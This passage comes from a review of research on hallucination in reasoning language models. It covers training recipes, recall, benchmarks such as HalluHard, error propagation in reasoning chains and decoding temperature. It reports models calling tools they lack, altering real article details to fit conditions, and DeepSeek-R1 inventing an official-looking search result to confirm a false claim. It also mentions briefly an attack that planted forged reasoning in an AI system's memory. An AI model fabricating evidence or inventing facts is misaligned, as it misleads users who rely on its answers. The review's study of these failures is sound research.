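| | GLM-4-Z1-9B | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-32B | +0.6 | +2.7 |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | −3.1 | −29.9 |
| | DeepMath-Zero | +0.6 | −20.1 |
| | DAPO-Qwen-32B | −3.8 | −5.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +0.1 | −5.7 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −2.3 | −1.1 |
| | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −3.3 | −16.0 |
| | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | −5.0 | +1.1 |
| | Qwen3-14B | −2.6 | +1.7 |

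All four models that went through both stages improved on both tests, though mostly by small amounts. The other eight lost accuracy on average across the two tests. These results don't show that the recipe caused the difference, because Yao and colleagues compared released models instead of training their own, so the training data, length of training and developer varied too. One of the four that improved, Qwen3-32B, is a single model compared with reasoning switched on and off.

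Lower accuracy also doesn't always mean more false statements. When asked for a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero repeated the same false quotation until it ran out of space and never gave an answer. Yao and colleagues call this *flaw repetition*: the model keeps returning to one faulty line of thought in slightly different words. They also describe *think-answer mismatch*, in which the final answer contradicts the reasoning. One distilled model settled on Freddie Keppard as the founder of the jazz group the Red Hot Peppers, then answered "Fred Hager". (The paper's answer key gives Keppard, though the group was Jelly Roll Morton's.)

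Flaw repetition appeared in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on SimpleQA and 5.6% of GLM-4-Z1-32B's. Think-answer mismatch appeared in 4.6% and 1.0%, respectively. Even for DeepMath-Zero, the two patterns together account for less than a quarter of the wrong answers, so most of its errors need another explanation.

The weaker recipes may damage calibration. Yao and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question ten times, took the share of samples giving the most common answer as the model's confidence, and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap fell from 0.146 for GLM-4-32B-Base to 0.120 for its reasoning version, but rose from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero.

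The evidence doesn't favour the simpler explanation that heavy retraining overwrites stored facts. GLM-4-Z1-32B's parameters had moved furthest from their starting values among the four pairs that Yao and colleagues measured, yet its accuracy went up.

### Worse results on other tests

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six ordinary models with six reasoning counterparts on TruthfulQA and two other hallucination tests. The reasoning models, which included DeepSeek-R1 and several models distilled from it, hallucinated much more often on all three.

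To find out why, they examined 200 questions that the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. Most of R1's errors came from incorrect reasoning steps. This helps explain why R1 did worse on these questions, but the sample leaves out questions on which reasoning corrected a wrong answer.

Li and Ng blame training that rewards only the final answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, only correct answers then change the model. If the model is right with probability $p$ and each correct answer produces a change of size $G$, the average change is $pG$ and its standard deviation is $G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The noise relative to the average is

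$$\frac{G\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{pG} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

At $p = 0.5$ this ratio is 1, but at $p = 0.01$ it is about 10. On hard questions, the model therefore learns from rare, large updates. Li and Ng add that training must keep the model's answers varied so that it can find the correct ones, which raises the risk of hallucination. And a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so training gives it no signal to change.

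These results show how training can stall on a hard question, but not why a model would start getting facts wrong that it used to get right. The proofs also use a simple form of training, whereas Li and Ng's own method scores each answer against other attempts at the same question. Under that method, a wrong answer does change the model whenever another attempt succeeds.

Their remedy is more persuasive than their theory. They added a reward for each sentence of the reasoning: 1 if the supplied evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. This improved mathematical reasoning and reduced hallucination in experiments with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Better reasoning therefore doesn't have to reduce factual accuracy, at least in models of that size.

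### Long answers

A long answer gives a model more chances to be wrong. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tested two reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of open-ended questions. An automatic checker, VeriScore, split each answer into claims and searched the web for support. The averages were as follows.

| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer |
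|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (ordinary) | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 |

QwQ-32B made more true claims than its counterpart, but a larger share of its claims were unsupported. On LongFact, one of the six sets, its averages imply about nine more supported claims per answer and about twenty more unsupported ones. Greater detail explains part of its lower precision, since a model that says more usually has to go beyond the facts it has learned best. DeepSeek-R1 was also less precise than DeepSeek-V3, but greater detail doesn't explain this because R1 gave fewer true claims.

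A reader might not notice the difference. A language model judge preferred each model's answers to its counterpart's, 68% of the time for QwQ-32B and 55% for R1.

Chen and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason, rewarding it for factual precision and for giving more helpful answers than the original model. Precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0 per answer. The reasoning format, training questions and reward all changed together, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them. Still, the result suggests that QwQ-32B and R1 did badly because of what their training rewarded, not because writing out reasoning is itself harmful.

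DeepSeek-R1 does better than DeepSeek-V3 on short questions in Yao and colleagues' tests but worse in the other two studies. These results are compatible because SimpleQA accuracy rewards guessing, so a model can score higher while making more false statements. Long answers also include details that a one-line answer doesn't need. Whether R1 hallucinates more than V3 therefore depends on the task and how false statements are counted.

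### Missing knowledge and failed recall

Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off avoids many of these difficulties, because its stored knowledge doesn't change. Such experiments also help show whether a model gets a fact wrong because it never stored it or because it stored it but can't produce it when asked. Either could explain ChatGPT's wrong birthdays for Mark Bils.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. They used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original passage up to the missing name and asked it either to continue the passage or to answer a question about the name. They counted the fact as stored if the model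 was right in more than half of its gradable replies on either task.

A fact counted as *known* only if the model answered four questions about it without the passage, again with a majority of correct replies to each. Two questions followed the fact's original direction ("Where did Oasis play its first gig?") and two reversed it ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?").

The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them with thinking off, and 11–12% with thinking on. For these models and facts, recall was a bigger problem than missing knowledge.

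Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a model has to pass only one of two tests to count as having stored a fact but all four to count as knowing it. Wikipedia facts are also relatively prominent, so the results may not apply to obscure birthdays. But differences between groups of facts also suggest that models have trouble recalling what they have stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages but only 63.3% of those from the least visited. Models also did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they could choose from a list, which suggests that they had stored the connection but had trouble producing the name.

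Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for facts from unpopular pages and 11.3 points for facts from popular ones. For GPT-5, it raised recall by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. It led to correct answers for only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored, and some of those answers may have come from inferences from other facts, lucky guesses or facts that the storage tests missed. Reasoning can therefore correct many false answers about things a model has learned, but it helps much less with information the model never learned.

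### How reasoning helps a model remember

Reasoning can help models answer questions that need no working out, such as "Where did Oasis play its first gig?", although it isn't obvious why. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated this with three models that let users switch reasoning on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured *pass@k*, which records whether at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Reasoning improved the score at every $k$, and in some cases nearly doubled it at high $k$. Reasoning therefore brought out correct answers that the models almost never gave otherwise.

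The researchers first tested whether the words of the reasoning mattered. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple factual questions built from templates.

Writing the dummy sentence only once helped less than repeating it many times. This suggests that the improvement doesn't come only from being in reasoning mode, and that the extra tokens let the model do useful computation that never appears in the text. On SimpleQA Verified, performance improved up to about 2,048 dummy tokens and then declined. No amount of dummy text matched real reasoning.

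The rest of the benefit seems to come from related facts that the model mentions in its reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with the question, with reasoning switched off. The model did much better than when it was given meaningless text of similar length.

For example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. When it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the researchers gave it the facts from that list, leaving out the statement that identified the tenth king. Gekhman and colleagues call this *factual priming*, by analogy with the way one memory makes a related one easier to retrieve.

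A model also risks priming itself with false facts. The researchers used a model with web search to check the facts in each chain, then compared chains with only correct facts to chains with at least one false fact.

| Question set | Correct answers, no false facts in the chain | Correct answers, at least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

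Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so these raw gaps exaggerate the link. Yu and colleagues therefore compared chains written for the same question, using only questions with at least ten chains of each kind. The gap shrank but didn't disappear. They caution that even this comparison doesn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, because they observed false facts rather than inserting them, and an earlier problem in the chain may have led to both.

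### Harder questions, more thinking and web search

Short questions are the most favourable case for reasoning. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests a less favourable one, conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, and another model asks two follow-ups in each conversation. Outside programming, models must cite a source for every factual claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist, is cited with the wrong details or doesn't support what the model attributes to it. For programming, a whole response fails if it contains an invented package, import or function call.

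Rates were high for every model in the February 2026 results. The table gives averages across the four subjects.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning on, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.8% | 76.8% | not tested |

Reasoning reduced the overall rate for both OpenAI models and made almost no difference to DeepSeek's. However, GPT-5.2's rate on medical guidelines rose slightly, from 72.7% to 74.0%.

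Making a reasoning model think for longer has uneven effects. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 gave more material at higher effort, but its reliability barely changed. Its rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% from low effort to high, while the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. Fan and colleagues checked at most five claims from each response, so a longer answer didn't count against a model simply because it contained more claims.

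*HalluWorld* (2026), which compares models' claims with a reference world whose facts are known, also found modest benefits from thinking. On the twelve hardest settings of its grid-world test, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average hallucination rate of 17.8% with thinking and 19.5% without, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rates of 17.9% and 20.0%. Thinking lowered the rate in seven of the twelve settings for each model, but raised it in three for Opus and four for Sonnet.

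Web search made a bigger difference than reasoning in HalluHard. It cut Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, the lowest rate of any configuration. Searching mainly helped models find real sources. On questions about research papers, it cut the share of Opus's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%.

Search was less effective at making the claims match those sources. With search, 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's still went beyond what the cited paper supported. One reason is that the models couldn't open the PDFs they found links to, so they often cited papers whose full text they had not read. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often than Opus did, while Opus relied more on encyclopedic sources, which probably explains some of the gap. Search also didn't help on every topic, and Opus's rate on programming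 questions rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

These rates differ greatly from results on simpler tests. GPT-5 with thinking and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, so researchers can no longer learn much from that benchmark about models that search. HalluHard is difficult because its questions require specialised detail, and because its judge, a language model, reads the cited source instead of checking only that it exists. In a check of ten responses about research, the judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

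### Reasoning and the decision to answer

Reasoning can also change how often a model answers instead of declining. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. Models were fairly good at declining when the item didn't exist, but guessed more often when it was real and obscure. A real item leaves some trace in the training data, so a guess has some chance of being right.

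With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more, especially on the obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. AbstentionBench, an earlier benchmark of unanswerable questions, had also found that reasoning reduces abstention. The evidence doesn't support a general rule in either direction, and the difference between models probably reflects what their developers rewarded in training.

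A reasoning model may also invent what it needs to complete a task. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), by Yin and colleagues, tests this with software tools such as a calculator or a search function. They gave models tasks with either no tools or only irrelevant ones, and recorded how often the models called a tool that they didn't have or that didn't fit. These errors became more common as reinforcement learning made a model better at reasoning tasks, even when the training problems were mathematical and involved no tools. Switching from direct answers to step-by-step thinking also made the errors more common, without any further training.

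Strict instructions can create the same kind of pressure. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026), Niimi asked models to recommend computer science articles that met several conditions, without any way of looking them up. The models often broke the conditions when reasoning was off. Turning it on made them do so less often, but they altered the details of real articles to fit the conditions and invented more articles. A score that measured only instruction following would therefore improve despite these false statements.

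### Is there a trade-off?

Many of these findings invite the conclusion that better reasoning comes at the price of more false statements. In their survey, Yu and colleagues propose a strict test of that claim. Take one specific change, such as a new training reward or a longer thinking budget. Let $\Delta R$ be its effect on reasoning ability and $\Delta F$ its effect on factual reliability, where higher is better for both. The change shows a trade-off if

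$$\Delta R > \delta_R \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta F < -\delta_F,$$

where $\delta_R$ and $\delta_F$ are the smallest gain and loss that would matter, which the researchers must choose in advance. The experiment must also keep everything else the same, use the same questions and graders for both versions, and rule out chance for both effects together.

Suppose both thresholds are 2 points, and a new reward raises mathematics scores by an average of 8 points and lowers factual accuracy by an average of 3. Both average changes exceed the thresholds. But if the plausible range for the factual effect runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 1, the experiment hasn't established a trade-off.

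Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources and found none that met the test, even after dropping its requirements about thresholds and statistical uncertainty. They explain what the best-known candidates lack.

| Study | What it compares | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Twelve reasoning models with their counterparts | Data, rewards and training methods differ together, and reasoning ability has no separate measure |
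| Chen and colleagues | Reasoning and ordinary models on long answers | The models differ in more than reasoning, and so does the detail of their answers |
| Li and Ng | Training with and without factuality rewards | Training for reasoning and for factuality changes together |
| Gekhman and colleagues | Chains with and without false facts | The experimenters did not insert the false facts |

Two other studies come closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. In one, switching on thinking in Qwen3 improved factual results overall, though it also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. The other varied how long models could think. Accuracy and hallucination rose and fell unevenly, partly because the models' willingness to answer also changed.

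The review leaves the question open because most of the studies weren't designed to answer it, so the lack of an answer isn't evidence that there is no effect. The test for a trade-off is also narrow, since it excludes training recipes that make a model less factual without improving its reasoning, even though these leave users worse off.

*The Reasoning Trap* claims to show that improving reasoning causes hallucination, but it and the review can both be right because they measure different things. Yu and colleagues treat experiments with unavailable tools as evidence about a model's actions, not about whether its factual claims are true. A call to a missing tool resembles a faithfulness error because it conflicts with the list of tools the model was given. Under a broader definition of reliability, the paper would therefore come much closer to showing that improving reasoning makes models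 less reliable, but it would still not show that the same training makes a model less accurate about birthdays or history. Reinforcement learning also teaches more than reasoning. If it rewards only completed tasks, it may teach a model to act even when it should stop, much as accuracy grading encourages guessing.

Separating these effects would take a controlled training experiment. Yu and colleagues suggest training several copies of one base model with the same data and amount of training, but with different rewards assigned at random. Researchers would then measure false answers, useful answers and unnecessary abstentions on the same questions. The experiment is expensive, which helps explain why researchers have relied so heavily on comparing models that companies had already released.

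## How does a mistake early in the reasoning reach the final answer?

The link that Gekhman and colleagues found between false facts in a chain and wrong answers could easily be causal, because a false claim becomes part of the input for every later step. Suppose a model has to work out how old Mark Bils turned in 2000, and it writes "Bils was born in 1985". The natural next step is to subtract 1985 from 2000. The model does this correctly and answers 15, when the right answer is 42.

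### Twenty steps at 98%

If a chain has 20 steps, and each step has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that the whole chain is free of errors is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around. If each step is right with probability $p$, the number of steps a model can take before its chance of a flawless run falls to $s$ is

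$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model has an even chance of completing about 34 steps without a mistake if each step is 98% reliable, about 69 steps at 99% and about 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps it can complete with the same chance of success.

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. These assumptions don't hold in real chains. One error can make another more likely, a model can notice and correct a mistake, and some mistakes have no effect because no later step uses them. A model can also reason correctly and then give a different answer from the one its reasoning reached. The 67% is therefore the chance of an error-free chain under these assumptions, and the share of correct answers could be higher or lower.

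### Two wrong answers, two different faults

Yu and colleagues count an error as *propagating* only if a later step depends on it. Repeating a false claim isn't enough, so the repeated flaws that Yao and colleagues observed don't count as propagation by themselves. Two traces in their survey illustrate the difference.

One problem asks for the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. It is easier to first replace each number with its remainder, which gives 1, 24, 27 and 30. Their product is 19,440, which leaves a remainder of 3. The model wrote 29 instead of 1 for the first remainder, got the other three wrong too, multiplied them and answered 27. This answer agrees with the model's reasoning, so a consistency check would not detect the error. Correcting only the first remainder wouldn't be enough to fix the answer, because the other three would still be wrong.

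These errors don't look independent, because with a 2% error rate, four independent mistakes in a row would happen about once in six million attempts. But the trace is a hand-picked illustration, so it can't show how common such clusters are.

The other problem asks which of three statements are enough to identify a two-digit number. The model correctly worked out that statement I gives 43 when combined with either II or III. It then claimed that II and III are enough without I, although each establishes only that the first digit is one more than the second, which is also true of 21 and 54. No later step used this claim. The correct option was E, but the model chose C, which contradicted its own valid results, and removing the faulty step would leave that contradiction in place.

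A score based on final answers doesn't distinguish between these two failures, but they need different repairs. The arithmetic requires checking the remainders before the model reuses them, while the other trace requires comparing the chosen option with the earlier results.

Visible reasoning can also give a false picture of how the model reached its answer. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the headquarters of a company founded by Robert Smith. Three of four sampled answers were New York, but their reasoning chains named different companies, including Smith Barney and Ogilvy. Perhaps the model was already likely to answer New York and generated a company to fit.

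### Snowballing in older models

Early chatbots often gave an answer first and justified it afterwards. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. It answered no and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason, but the product is 9685, and 9677 is prime. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. The researchers called it *hallucination snowballing* when a model generates a false claim to support an earlier mistake, although it can identify the claim as false when asked about it separately.

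"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. Such questions take several steps to answer, but both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. The explanation that followed had to match that answer, even if it was wrong. GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of the questions correctly, and ChatGPT 39.9%. When asked separately about the false claims in their explanations, GPT-4 recognised 87% of them as false and ChatGPT 67%. These rates may somewhat overstate the models' ability to spot errors, because every claim in the check was false and a model inclined to say "no" would do well.

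Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question led both models to answer all the senator questions correctly and cut their error rates to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. When GPT-4 still gave a wrong answer, its chain of reasoning nearly always contained a claim that it could identify as false when asked about it separately. Reasoning first prevented most early commitments to an answer, but a mistake within the chain could still lead to others.

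### What newer models do

Reasoning models normally work through a problem before they answer, so they avoid the original cause of snowballing. Sinha and colleagues tested whether past errors still affect them. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them look up one word at a time and keep a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. With thinking off, the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

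Models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell somewhat even when all the earlier replies were correct, so the length of the conversation was part of the cause. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*, and suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. Larger models were no less affected by it.

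Thinking removed the effect and let models carry out far more steps in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without a chain of thought, while DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. By the formula above, a model needs an error rate of about one in 3,000 steps to have an even chance of completing 2,100 without a mistake.

This is strong evidence that newer models can ignore their past errors on a simple, well-defined task. But the planted errors were in earlier replies, where a thinking model can work out the next step from scratch. The experiment doesn't show that a model will reject a false premise in the chain of reasoning it is currently writing.

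Results on harder questions are less encouraging. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers from the user or the model into conversations about graduate-level science. Of the wrong answers that seven open-weight models then gave, more than 75% repeated a mistake already in the conversation. Some repeats would happen by chance because the questions are multiple choice. But the models also became more confident after seeing an earlier answer, even a wrong one, so low entropy can be a sign that a model is copying.

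The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models keep a written counter that rose by one each turn. The counter stayed accurate in conditions where the running total, which needs a lookup and an addition every turn, had failed.

### How a false claim gains support

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, traced false claims through DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They asked the model about RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards, because these provide a clear record of what is true. Some questions were sound, while others contained three deliberate errors. The table compares reasoning chains that led to correct answers with those that led to hallucinated ones.

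| Average per chain | Correct answers, sound questions | Hallucinated answers, sound questions | Hallucinated answers, questions with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 36.8 | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| False claims | 0.25 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Explicit reflections | 4.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Times each key claim appears | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

In its hallucinated answers to sound questions, R1 corrected 42% of the false claims it had introduced and rejected another 13%. But it still accepted about three false claims per chain, and one is enough to make an answer wrong.

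In one case, R1 was asked which document RFC 3866 had replaced. It wrongly identified RFC 3866 as a standard for email headers, when it deals with language tags in directory services. R1 went back over the claim several times, then described what a web search would show and made up an official-looking page with an author and date. It treated this page as confirmation and wrongly concluded that RFC 3866 had replaced nothing.

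When questions contained planted errors, R1 corrected or rejected about three quarters of them, but it introduced about five false claims of its own per reasoning chain. Sometimes it recognised that the question was wrong and still invented facts that would make its premise true. R1 corrected all three errors in all five of its sampled answers for only 92 of the 863 questions written for this test.

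Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection amplifies hallucination. The individual traces show that this can happen, but the averages are weaker evidence because a model may reflect more when it is already having difficulty. The types of question also differed between groups. The sound questions that R1 got wrong were about details such as publication dates, while those it got right required explanations. The researchers based their claim that R1 grew more confident in its errors on reading the traces, and didn't measure its confidence numerically.

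### Does correcting one step change the outcome?

Lu and colleagues found the first false claim in each of 40 hallucinated traces. They inserted a correction before, at or after that claim, removed the rest of the trace and had a model continue from the correction. The model accepted 71.8% of the edits, but only 22.5% of the cases ended without a hallucination. Earlier corrections had more influence than later ones.

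Some continuations used the correction but then introduced a new mistake. Others contradicted it. The researchers also inserted a false claim into 30 traces that had led to correct answers. In some cases the false claim reached the final answer, while in others the model dropped it after a few steps and still answered correctly.

The full DeepSeek-R1 wrote the original traces, but a much smaller distilled model with 14 billion parameters wrote the continuations. This is an important weakness of the experiment, because some failures may reflect the smaller model's lack of knowledge about internet standards. Yu and colleagues add that the two percentages can't be combined to give the chance of recovery after an accepted edit, because they have different denominators.

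Missing knowledge could still explain the low recovery rate, because correcting one false statement about RFC 3866 doesn't give the model the other facts it needs. An arithmetic error may be easier to repair, because the model can recalculate everything that follows.

Yu and colleagues rate the evidence that unchecked claims accumulate in long chains of reasoning as limited or mixed. The most direct evidence of reuse they found comes from an attack that planted forged reasoning in a system's memory, which later resurfaced and affected the system's work. This shows that stored errors can spread, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

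### Where a false step can come from

Researchers have also studied why a model makes the initial mistake. In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, an ICML paper, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to write valid paths between points in artificial networks. Each point represents something like a person, and each link represents a relation. The models made two kinds of error, at different stages of training.

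In *path reuse*, the model follows links it has memorised instead of those in the prompt. If the prompt links John to Kim and Kim to Scott, the model may go straight from John to Scott because that link appeared elsewhere in training. This faithfulness error was common early in training, and it persisted when the model was trained on only 0.1% of the available examples.

In *path compression*, the model skips points on a route it has seen many times. For example, if the true path runs from David to John to Kim and the three names often appear together, the model may learn to jump from David to Kim, although those two points are not linked. These errors increased with further training. In a network of 1,000 points divided into 50 communities, accuracy peaked at 97% and then fell to 85%, while with 10 communities it fell only from 100% to 98%. The model tended to skip poorly connected points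 that bridge two communities.

A chain with a compressed path can still reach the correct answer, so compression is another way for a false step to precede a correct answer. Further training partly fixed the problem. Reinforcement learning that rewarded valid links raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, and did so more reliably than training on more examples.

The experiments explain how false links can form in these small models, which were trained repeatedly on the same data. Dai and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they turned the paths into short stories about people, but they didn't show that this pattern causes errors in commercial models. Their theory also concerns what a model learns during training, so it can't explain how an error spreads once the model has written it.

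### Looking for signs inside the model

An error that fits the surrounding argument is hard to spot by reading, so Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025, published at ICLR 2026) examined the model's internal activity in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*. A transformer processes each token through a series of layers, and researchers can convert the activity at any layer into a provisional prediction of the next token. Sun and colleagues compare the predictions from several late layers with the final one and call the average difference the *reasoning score*. A low score means that the prediction had already settled, which they interpret as shallow pattern-matching, while a higher score suggests that the model was still working something out.

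As a test, the researchers added irrelevant remarks to mathematics problems. Steps in which the remarks misled the model scored significantly lower than other steps. Very high scores could also be a bad sign. In hallucinated traces, a sudden jump in the score often marked a step where the model wrongly changed something that had been right.

Hallucinated traces had more variable scores in their early steps. In their later steps, the transformer's attention mechanism also gave more weight to earlier steps with unusually low or high scores. This fits the idea that models return to their mistakes but doesn't prove it, because a step with an unusual score may not be false, and the answer may not depend on a step that receives more attention.

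Sun and colleagues combined these signals into a detector. Given one hallucinated and one truthful trace from a 7-billion-parameter model, it ranked the hallucinated one as more suspicious 80% of the time on mathematics, 74% on questions that combine several facts and 65% on science. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o did better on science, with 70%, just by reading the traces. The detector is useful for research, but it needs access to internal activity that commercial services don't provide.

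### Why longer answers contain more errors

Error propagation could also explain why long factual answers tend to be less accurate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation against two others in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. One is that models become less accurate when they have more text to take into account. The other, *facts exhaustion*, is that a model uses its most reliable facts first and then has to include less certain ones.

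GPT-4o wrote biographies of 183 people. An automatic checker split each biography into facts and compared them with Wikipedia and, if necessary, Google results. The checker agreed with human annotators 89% of the time. Factual precision fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, about 89.5% of the facts in the extra 400 words were accurate.

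Researchers tested how errors spread by changing a fact in a text's opening sentence, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and having GPT-4o write the rest.

| Factual precision | Original opening | Falsified opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The false opening had almost no effect on what followed. In unaltered biographies, a fact was slightly more likely to be wrong if the one just before it was wrong, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the link disappeared for facts further apart.

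The length of the preceding text didn't explain the decline either. GPT-4o wrote about a person's early life and then about their career. When the early-life section grew from about 100 words to 400, the precision of the career section fell only from 92.5% to 92.3%.

The results favoured facts exhaustion. When GPT-4o wrote 400 words on a single topic, either early life or career, its average precision was 86.0%. When it covered both in 400 words, precision rose to 88.3%. Other pairs of topics gave similar gains. Since the total length was the same, precision probably rose because the model didn't have to go as deep into either topic.

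The study covers one model, and its tests of causes used only biographies, where most facts don't depend on one another. Ford's films, for example, are the same whatever his date of birth. In a calculation, a wrong remainder changes every product that uses it, so the findings don't rule out error propagation in mathematics or logic. For a long factual answer, though, they suggest that a user would gain more from asking for less detail on an obscure subject than from correcting the first mistake.

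## Does changing how each token is picked reduce hallucination?

Setting the temperature to zero, the usual advice, makes the model always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding). This prevents errors caused by random sampling, but it can't prevent a false birth year if the model gives the wrong token the highest probability. In most recent tests, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 made little difference to factual accuracy. Rules that adjust how tokens are picked according to the model's uncertainty have shown some gains, mostly in mathematics.

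### Unlucky draws and wrong favourites

Suppose a model has to give the birth months of two people. For the first person, the right month has a probability of 0.6, and two wrong months have 0.3 and 0.1. For the second, the right month has 0.3, and two wrong months have 0.5 and 0.2. The table gives the chance that the model picks the right month.

| Rule | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
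| Temperature 1 | 60% | 30% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 24% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

Greedy decoding makes one answer always right and the other always wrong, so if the two cases are equally common, average accuracy rises only from 45% to 50%.

Greedy decoding is still the best way to pick a single token if the model is calibrated, so that a token with a probability of 0.3 is right 30% of the time. Its accuracy is then the highest probability in the list, $p_{\max}$. Sampling picks token $i$ with probability $p_i$ and is right with the same probability, so its accuracy is

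$$\sum_i p_i^2 \;\le\; p_{\max}\sum_i p_i = p_{\max}.$$

If three possible answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and these match how often each is correct, greedy decoding is right 50% of the time and sampling 38%. This advantage shrinks as the model has less information about the answer. For a birthday that wasn't in the training data, all 365 dates are equally probable, so both methods are right once in 365 attempts on average.

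A low temperature can also hide the model's uncertainty. ChatGPT gave three different birthdays for Mark Bils, which was a useful sign that its answers were unreliable. Greedy decoding would normally have given the same false date each time. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on industrial uses of language models, doesn't treat temperature as a remedy for hallucination. A low setting makes answers more repeatable, but it can't supply missing knowledge or correct a false association in the model's parameters.

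### What happens when the temperature changes

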